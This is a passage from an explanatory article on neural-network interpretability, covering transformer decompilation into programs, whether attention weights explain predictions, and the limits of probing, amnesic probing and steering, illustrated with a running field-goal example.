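When a gate closes, a constant replaces the connection's value, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. The researchers tune these constants to do as little damage as possible, which makes this a fairer ablation than setting values to zero. A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well, so they try many values of λ.

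They start with connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines of code, and consider individual lines only when few are left, so they never have to write out all 16 million.

#### Simplifying what is left

The surviving lines still contain large matrices of learned numbers. The researchers try to replace each matrix with an operation from a small library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". If nothing in the library fits, they push the entries towards zero and whole numbers and read the matrix as a heat map.

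A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. This standard is strict because the program has to agree with the network at every position where the prediction counts. A program that agreed on 99.9% of tokens would match a whole 100-token answer only about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

### A copying program, line by line

One of the models learned to copy a list in which no item appears twice. It has two layers with one head each. Given a start marker, the numbers 27, 21 and 25, and a separator, it should write 27, 21, 25 and an end marker. This is the program Huang and colleagues extracted, in slightly simplified notation and with more descriptive names:

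```
1  one_back   = select(query=pos, key=pos, key == query - 1)
2  previous   = aggregate(one_back, token)
3  match      = select(query=token, key=previous, key == query)
4  next_item  = aggregate(match, token)
5  item_score = project(next_item)
6  end_score  = project(constant)
7  prediction = softmax(item_score + end_score)
```

At each position, lines 1 and 2 store the token just before it. The position of the 27 now holds the start marker, the position of the 21 holds 27, the position of the 25 holds 21, and the separator's position holds 25.

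Line 3 compares the current token with these stored tokens. A special rule matches the separator with the position that holds the start marker. That is the position of the 27, so line 4 retrieves 27, line 5 gives it a high score, and the model writes 27.

The current token is now 27, and line 3 matches it with the position that stores 27. Line 4 retrieves 21 from that position, and the model writes it. The same steps then produce 25. When 25 is the current token, only the separator's position stores 25. Line 5 ignores special tokens, so no number gets a high score, and the constant in line 6 shifts the prediction towards the end marker.

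The first four lines are an induction head, which researchers had already found by studying attention patterns. But this method produced a complete program, including the rules for starting and stopping, without anyone specifying what to look for.

The program also shows when copying would fail. If the list were 27, 21, 27, 25, both 21 and 25 would follow a 27, so line 4 would average them instead of returning the right one.

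The model's training data contained no lists with repeated items. On a related task, copying strings of two constantly repeating symbols, even the best model failed completely on the longest inputs.

The final program copied essentially every test list correctly and matched the network on 94% of them. The 94% figure is puzzling because the network was right more than 99% of the time at every length. Each list has only one correct answer, so the program and the network should agree more often.

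### What the other programs look like

On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model length-generalised, meaning it got at least 90% right on inputs of length 101 to 150. Huang and colleagues decompiled models into programs for all eight. No model length-generalised on the other three tasks, which were copying with repeats, binary addition and parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s), and the researchers could not turn any of those models into a program.

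They also trained models on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Models length-generalised on 14 of these, and decompilation worked for 9 of the 14. It also failed for the three languages on which models did not length-generalise.

The program with 16,201,616 lines came from a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines. The first averages all the tokens so far, which gives each letter's share of the text. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third applies softmax. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, pruning reduced a 56-line program to one equivalent to these three lines.

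The sorting program is the most relevant to the field goals, because its first step is to find the smallest number. At the separator, a head attends most to the smallest number in the list. At each number after that, it attends to larger numbers and favours the smallest of them, so at 21 it attends most to 25, and at 25 it attends most to 27. An element-wise operation then picks the number with the most attention. Someone who thought only in Python might never have considered this method, which uses neither a running minimum nor comparisons between pairs.

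For brackets nested up to four deep, the model has to decide when another opening bracket is allowed. Attention computes averages, so it provides the share of each token and not the count. The extracted program gets around this by using the start marker, which appears exactly once, as a unit of measurement. It allows another opening bracket when

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of the start marker

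Multiplying both sides by the length of the text turns this into the correct rule, that fewer than four brackets are open.

Programs can also reveal changes in how a model works that don't show up in its accuracy. Huang and colleagues decompiled one copying model at two points in its training. The earlier version matched tokens with two separate comparisons and added the scores. The later version first combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. Both versions solved the task almost perfectly.

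### How strong is the evidence?

These results are the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce a short, general program, but the link between yielding a program and length generalisation is looser than the main results suggest. The researchers trained ten models for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random seed. Of the 80 models, 56 length-generalised and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups were not identical. On one task, two models yielded programs although none of the ten length-generalised. On another, all ten length-generalised but only seven yielded programs.

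Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from the same experiment, in which all ten models that found the most frequent letter yielded the same program, even though pruning had left seven different patterns of connections. The program seems to capture something these networks share that a diagram of their connections would not show.

Failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that a model without a general procedure has no short program to find, so failing to decompile it is a finding about the model. This is reasonable for parity and addition, but it doesn't explain all the failures. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, because that model's layer normalisation couldn't be replaced with a constant. Changing the 4 in the rule above to a 3 gives a short program for depth 3, so either this model used a more complicated procedure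 or the method missed a simple one.

The programs also vary in how readable they are. Library operations replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations. The rest remain as matrices or functions that a person has to interpret. The sorting program has five lines, but the first refers to a table with more than 22,000 entries, one for every pair of 150 numbers. Simplifying a program can also make it less faithful to the network. The match fell from 92% to 80% in one case and from 94% to 86% in another, both below the researchers' threshold. Alternative models for the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above the threshold.

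Matching outputs alone can't identify a program. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates, yet transformers based on each of them were right at least 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues have evidence beyond matching outputs, because they derive their programs from the weights. Their results were also fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run with a match above 90% led to the same program.

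The main limitation is that Huang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a language model. Each of their transformers learned one artificial task, and the largest had four layers. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied. But they suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads in real language models are a good reason to look for them.

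### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues gave up exact translation in return for scale. They studied BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Instead of deriving code from the weights, they asked another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write Python functions that imitate each head:

1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record the head's attention weights.
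2. Show the strongest weights to Claude and ask for a function that predicts the whole attention pattern from the text alone.
3. Compare the prediction with the real pattern, show Claude its best and worst cases, and let it revise the function once.
4. Pool the functions written for all the heads, and give each head whichever one fits it best.

The whole library cost about $150 to produce. A typical function might attend to the previous token, the first token or a grammatically related word. For grammar, the functions can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose labels come from its own trained model, so a short, readable function may rely on another model that isn't readable.

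#### The overlap score

To measure the fit, the researchers compare each real weight A with the predicted weight Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The score is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to "21" and 0.1 to "27", and a program predicts that all of it goes to the first token. The smaller of the two values at each token add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54.

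That is a fairly high score for a program that missed both numbers. If the first token is an attention sink, the program may have missed everything that matters, because the overlap score, like a raw attention map, does not account for the size of the value vectors.

#### Which figures to trust

The paper's figures don't all agree. The abstract describes a set of fewer than 1,000 programs and a median overlap as high as 70%. The main text reports 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, and mean overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. An appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

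The lower means are probably safer, because they fit another result in the main text. Choosing the best program from the library, instead of the one written for the head, improved the overlap by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. These gains equal the differences between the appendix's figures (0.46 to 0.61, and 0.28 to 0.67). The claim that larger models are easier to describe also needs caution, since the appendix calls Llama's scores "generally moderate" compared with GPT-2's. BERT had the worst fit of the four models.

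The program that best described a head was written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and in all but one of 704 cases for TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads, which is plausible because many heads do similar things. But it also means that Claude usually failed to work out what a head does from examples of its behaviour, and that much of the improvement came from searching a large library of programs.

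#### Replacing heads with programs

A better test is to put the programs into the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of real heads with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads where the two overlapped most. They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. According to the abstract, the average increase was "as low as" 16% when they replaced 25% of heads. That figure appears only in the abstract, and the wording suggests it is the most favourable result.

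It matters which program replaces a head. When the researchers used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. They also removed the same heads by setting their output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama, removal did more damage than matched programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed.

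Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads with the highest overlap are mostly attention sinks, which the model can almost do without. This weakens the main result, because the heads that are easiest to describe often do the least. In GPT-2, a large share of the well-described heads just attend to the first token. Replacing heads with programs works better than removing them, so the programs preserve something, but for these heads it may be little more than the sink's small contribution.

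The tests on six question-answering benchmarks have the same problem. The models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced by programs, but removing the heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and roughly a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The best evidence for the programs comes from the heads replaced later, because removing those did more harm than replacing them.

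Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only part of a head. It predicts the attention pattern directly from the text, while the head computes it from what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so the two may reach the same pattern in different ways. The head's value vectors and output matrix also stay in place when the program's pattern replaces its own, so the program doesn't explain what the head copies.

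## Do attention patterns and decodable information affect the output?

An attention map or a probe can be right about what is inside a network and still tell us nothing about its output. A toy network makes this easy to see. It reads a match report and works out two facts, s and o. The value of s is 1 if there was a field goal under 22 yards and 0 if not, and o is 1 if the match went to overtime. The network's task is to answer whether there was a field goal under 22 yards. It computes

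output = 4s + 0o − 2

and answers yes if the result is positive.

Two probes trained on the pair (s, o) would perfectly predict the short field goal and overtime, respectively. An ablation shows that the network ignores overtime, which the probes' accuracy does not. For a match with both a short field goal and overtime, the output is 2. Setting s to 0 changes the output to −2, which flips the answer, while setting o to 0 leaves it at 2.

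Attention weights can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to "21" and 0.1 to "27", but both positions have the same value vector, v. The head's output is 0.9v + 0.1v = v, and swapping the two weights also gives v. A map of the weights would be accurate in either case, but it wouldn't explain the output.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for this problem in small text classifiers. Most used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also carries information about its neighbours. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews (the SST and IMDB datasets), sorting news articles by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital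 records and answering questions about short texts.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on SST, but only about 0.1 on a task that separated posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

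The agreement was much stronger in models without a recurrent network. When a simpler encoder processed each word separately, τ rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on the hockey and baseball posts. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the BiLSTM, which mixes information between words before attention weighs them.

In their better-known experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. For each text, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

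For one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Moving the attention to "was" left the probability at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the attention weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. Someone who saw only the original weights would have thought that "waste" determined the prediction.

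The exceptions included cases where the model found diabetes in a hospital record. Changing the attention usually changed those predictions, probably because a few words in the record were almost conclusive.

### Zeroing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used ablation instead. They trained classifiers on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Then they set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

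Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were often close in size, so attention did contain some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. This effect is surprisingly weak, given that these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is that the texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough for the decision.

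Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the largest weights first should change the decision after few removals. This order usually needed fewer removals than a random one, but ranking the weights by their gradients often worked better. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results.

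### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. IMDB reviews average 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights can produce the same one.

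They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by training the same models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. They compared F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both datasets because changing attention in a model that hardly benefits from it gives little evidence about models that do. The drop was larger for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

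Next they trained whole models to be adversaries. Each adversary had to match the original model's predictions while attending differently on every text, using one set of parameters throughout:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ rewards attention that differs more from the original. Training an adversary this way was harder than choosing weights separately for each text, but on the four remaining datasets it produced adversaries whose attention had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original, with almost no loss of F1.

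Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that had learned them. They trained a simpler classifier that looked at each word separately, and gave it a fixed set of attention weights for every text. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
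| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights the classifier learned for itself, and on three of the four datasets the adversary's weights were far worse. The original weights clearly aren't arbitrary. But this test measures whether they pick out words that are useful for the task, not whether the BiLSTM relied on those words. The adversaries were also more extreme than the ones that had kept their accuracy. The diabetes adversary's own predictions had already fallen to an F1 of 0.690.

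### What alternative weights prove

Alternative weights give the same prediction from the vectors the model had already computed, so the original weights were not necessary for that prediction. This rules out the claim that the model called the review negative only because its attention layer focused on "waste".

This result doesn't prove that the word "waste" was unimportant. The BiLSTM may have copied information about "waste" into the vector at "was", in which case the original and alternative attention maps would both draw on the same word. To find out, a researcher would have to change the word in the review and run the whole model again. The alternative weights also don't prove that the original weights played no part, since the model used the original weights to compute its average. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

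The adversarial models show that a model's predictions don't determine its attention. This doesn't mean the first model's attention is misleading, because a second model that makes the same predictions while attending to other words may work differently. Each model's attention could then be a faithful guide to that model.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a good explanation of why changing the weights had so little effect. In these classifiers the final layer is linear, and the attention weights α sum to 1, so the score for the whole text is an average of the scores that each word's vector h would get alone:

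W(Σ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

If every vector would score 3 alone, their weighted average also scores 3, whatever the weights are. The researchers found roughly this. On the news articles, a single vector alone gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89 on average, though most words in an article aren't about its topic. The BiLSTM had spread the answer across the whole text before the attention layer combined the vectors, so the situation resembled the toy example with two identical value vectors.

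Tutek and Šnajder then retrained the models with a penalty that kept each vector close to its own word. Shuffling the attention weights now reduced F1 on IMDB by 43 percentage points, compared with 13 before, so the predictions depended much more on attention. F1 with the unshuffled weights fell by only about one point. The penalty is useful for someone designing a new classifier, but it doesn't make the attention maps of existing models more reliable.

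### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that the dispute had skipped an obvious question. Most people in it wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and other methods already existed for that purpose. These are called input-saliency methods. A simple one multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

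saliency of xᵢ = xᵢ · (∂output / ∂xᵢ)

In the toy network at the start of this section, treat s and o as the inputs. The gradient is 4 for s and 0 for o. If both inputs are 1, their saliencies are also 4 and 0, which correctly shows that overtime doesn't matter. Gradients also reflect every step between the input and the output, while an attention weight describes only one. Computing the gradients takes only one extra backward pass through the network.

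Their argument against attention is convincing for raw weights, but saliency methods have problems too. Some give unreliable results, and deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Scores for single words also can't show how words interact. AT2, which fits attention to the effects of ablations, has since outperformed gradients, which weakens the case against attention.

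Combining attention weights with gradients can also help identify the words that affect a model's decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) tested this on five kinds of encoder, including BERT. With one common form of attention, deleting the word with the largest weight changed 8.4% of decisions, and choosing the word by weight multiplied by gradient raised this to 11.7%. Adding a learned score for each word in the vocabulary raised it further to 14.0%, but made raw attention weights slightly worse at identifying the words that mattered.

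Bastings and Filippova also pointed out that the dispute was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. They cited evidence that making attention weights equal harms machine translation much more than text classification. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, so attention can't be dispensable in general. Whether a particular attention pattern matters is still an open question for each model and head.

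### Redirecting attention in generative models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied the question in models that generate text. They focused on function words, which they defined as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. According to one theory, these words help a model carry information forward through a sentence. If that depends on how much attention the words receive, giving them more should help the model use earlier context.

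To test this, they added a constant δ to the attention score of every function word before softmax:

new weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B), where B = δ for function words and 0 for other words

They tried values of δ up to 2, using the same value in every head of every layer. A δ of 2 multiplies a function word's weight by about 7.4 relative to any non-function word. But function words are common and the weights must sum to 1, so each one's share rises by much less. In the two models for which they report figures, average attention to function words rose by 16% and 24%.

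There was little or no benefit:

| Model | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 5.0 points worse |

The researchers conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of the attention they receive. Their evidence is that inserting commas between clauses harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words. Unlike extra attention to an existing comma, a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute something. The conclusion is plausible, but the random words also went into random places, so placement may explain part of the difference.

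The redirection experiment has several weaknesses. Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved for words five tokens back, but not at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where much of the interest lies. They ran the Llama models with only two random seeds, and no model had more than 3.3 billion parameters. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but their only formula for it describes how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear how directly the results measure the models' predictions.

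Their second argument against average attention doesn't work. They measured how quickly attention fell with distance and how well the models retrieved a name from several sentences earlier. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B beat the distractors in 84% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. Attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in Llama, so the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved better. The researchers nevertheless present the retrieval result as the opposite of what the attention measurements would lead one to expect.

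Even if flawless, the redirection experiment would support only a narrow conclusion, because boosting all heads equally could help some and harm others, with no overall effect. Average attention can predict a model's behaviour poorly even when particular heads, such as induction heads, are essential.

### Information a model doesn't need

The dispute over probes has developed similarly. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on a task for which a certain property was useless, then tested whether a probe could still detect that property.

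The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so distinguishing past from present would not help a model trained on them. They trained a second model on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both models for tense on new sentences.

The probes scored almost the same on both models. With one type of BiLSTM, accuracy was 82.8% for the model that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for the other model. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular or plural gave similar results.

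Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors and trained on the ordinary pairs, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In a separate test with artificial data, models encoded a property that was random noise with respect to their task. Training doesn't particularly push a network to discard information that does no harm. A high probe score therefore isn't evidence that the model needed the property, let alone used it for a given answer.

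A large language model is trained to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property of a text will be useful for some predictions. The model therefore probably uses tense for some predictions, but it may not use it to answer the match report question.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, use linear probes to choose what to ablate. They train a probe for a property, remove the direction it found from the activations, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure its performance.

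For a probe with weights w, removing its direction from an activation x gives

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

In the earlier probe example, w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.5). This gives w · x = 1.5 and w · w = 5, so x′ = (1, 0.5) − 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.4, 0.8). The probe's score is now 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.

The example also shows that removing one feature from an activation can strengthen another. The model represented the short field goal along (1, 0) with strength 0.75 and overtime along (1, 2) with strength 0.25. The new activation is 0.4 × (1, 2), so the field goal is gone and overtime has strengthened from 0.25 to 0.4. If the model's output changed, either effect could be responsible.

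Elazar and colleagues use two controls for such side effects. First, they remove the same number of random directions. Separately, they give the model back the correct labels and retrain its last step to see whether the missing property accounts for the damage.

They applied the method to BERT's final layer. The table shows how often BERT correctly filled in a hidden word, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT before | Property removed | Random directions removed |
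|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Basic part of speech | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Probes found both basic parts of speech and the starts of phrases with about 85% accuracy. But removing the information about parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 24 percentage points, while removing the information about phrase starts lowered it by less than one. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs. In some sentences, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say".

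The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Removing them took 820 directions in total, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors, and removing random directions did exactly as much damage. In a version of the experiment where BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing grammatical relations did somewhat more damage than removing random directions, but both removals left almost nothing of the vector.

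Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property to the model's output. With only six properties, that could easily be chance, but two of them had similar probe scores and differed in importance, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much a property matters.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, despite the small effect for phrases. When the researchers removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the effect was largest in the middle of the network, around layers 5 to 7. BERT may have used the information there and kept it afterwards. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. In some cases, later layers recovered part of the removed property, so the model must have kept it in another form.

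### Pushing along a probe's direction

Researchers can strengthen a property instead of removing it. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Marks and Tegmark did this with their direction for truth.

Steering needs a control, because any large enough push will change a model's output. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), researchers used 200 questions to find a direction associated with correct answers and tested it on 617 others. Going from a strong push against the direction to a strong push along it shifted the results by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction shifted them by −0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the original by −0.3, and neither shift was significant.

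Other attempts have failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of turning a probe for correct answers into an intervention, including pushing the model's activations along the probe's weights. The outputs changed, but not in the intended direction. The tests were small, and even in larger tests such a failure wouldn't show that the model ignores the property.

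The reason is that the best direction for detecting a property usually isn't the best one for changing it. In the example above, the probe's weights are a mixture of the two properties' directions:

(2, −1) = 2.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 2)

Pushing along them therefore strengthens the short field goal but weakens overtime. Pushing along the difference of means, which points along (1, 0) here, would change only the field goal.

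Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a continuous range of directions between the two extremes:

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the property, Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as a good probe does, while a very large λ gives the difference between the averages. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the strength of each push so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

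For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the averages. This held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and property. Pushing along a trained probe's weights is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a model uses a property.

Adding a direction can change a model's output even when the model also represents the same information in other ways. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction changed the language in which a model wrote, but removing that direction did not completely erase the model's choice of language.

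A model may also represent the right answer and fail to give it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same forward pass, on questions about which of two things causes the other. According to its subtitle, models can encode the direction of causation while their answers "fail to express" it. In such cases, it is useful to look for the later step that loses the information.

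### Settling a particular case

Suppose a language model reads the report with field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards and correctly answers yes when asked whether any was under 22 yards. One attention head gives "21" a weight of 0.79 just before the answer, and a probe at the same position detects a short field goal. Different experiments would test whether the attention weight affects the answer and whether the information detected by the probe does.

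To test the attention weight, researchers could move most of the 0.79 from "21" to "25" in that head alone and recompute all the later layers. As a control, they would move the same amount between two unrelated words. If only the first change lowers the logit of "yes", the head's attention to "21" contributes to the answer. If neither does, other heads may supply the same information, so the next step is to simultaneously redirect every head that attends to "21".

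For the probe, they could transfer just the detected property between two prompts. They would run the model on the original report and on one where 31 replaces 21, so that the right answer is no. If x is the activation from the second report, x* the activation from the first, w the probe's weights and d the difference between the average activations, the new activation is

x + ((w · x* − w · x) / (w · d)) d

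The formula uses the probe to measure the property and the difference between averages to change it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose x = (0.25, 0.5) and x* = (1, 0.5). Here x contains overtime but no short field goal. With d = (1, 0), the formula adds 0.75 × (1, 0) to x and gives (1, 0.5). The short field goal is now present at its original strength, and overtime hasn't changed.

If the model switches from no to yes, and a random change of the same size doesn't cause the switch, the property at that position can change the answer. The reverse transfer, from the report with 31 into the original, tests whether the answer depends on the property being there. If neither transfer changes the answer, the researchers should repeat the test at other layers and positions, and at several positions together, before concluding that the model doesn't use the property. They would still have to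 show that the probe detects short field goals and not something that occurs alongside them.

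## Does a probe measure what its label says?

Suppose the match reports used to fit the field goal probe never mention a missed kick. Then "the shortest field goal was under 22 yards" and "the report mentions a kick of under 22 yards" are true of exactly the same reports, so a probe that detects the short kick would score as well as one that detects the short field goal. The difference would show only on a report with a short miss but no short field goal, such as one with field goals of 27 and 25 yards and a miss from 19.

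A probe can also score well by doing the task itself. If the activations contain all three distances, a powerful enough probe could compare them even if the model never does. Researchers developed tests for this problem several years before they had a clear example of the other problem.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their main example was a probe that assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For comparison, they built a control task from the same words and tags:

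1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels.

In the real task, "kick" is a noun in "a long kick" and a verb in "they kick". In the control task it might be an adverb both times. No rule of grammar predicts that, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

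selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

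The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points, but it was also far better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its small advantage may have nothing to do with ELMo. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units made it much more selective while barely lowering its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the usual way to restrain one, didn't reliably make probes more selective.

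Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer because a word's identity is easier to read there, which helps predict its part of speech.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the best ones test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by decoding the activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1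 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

High selectivity does not show that the activations encode the target property, although a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it as a sign that they do. A probe that detects short kicks, whether or not they score, would be as selective as one that detects short field goals, because neither has to memorise arbitrary labels.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. Activations identify the word, and in a control task the word determines the tag.

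### Counting the bits

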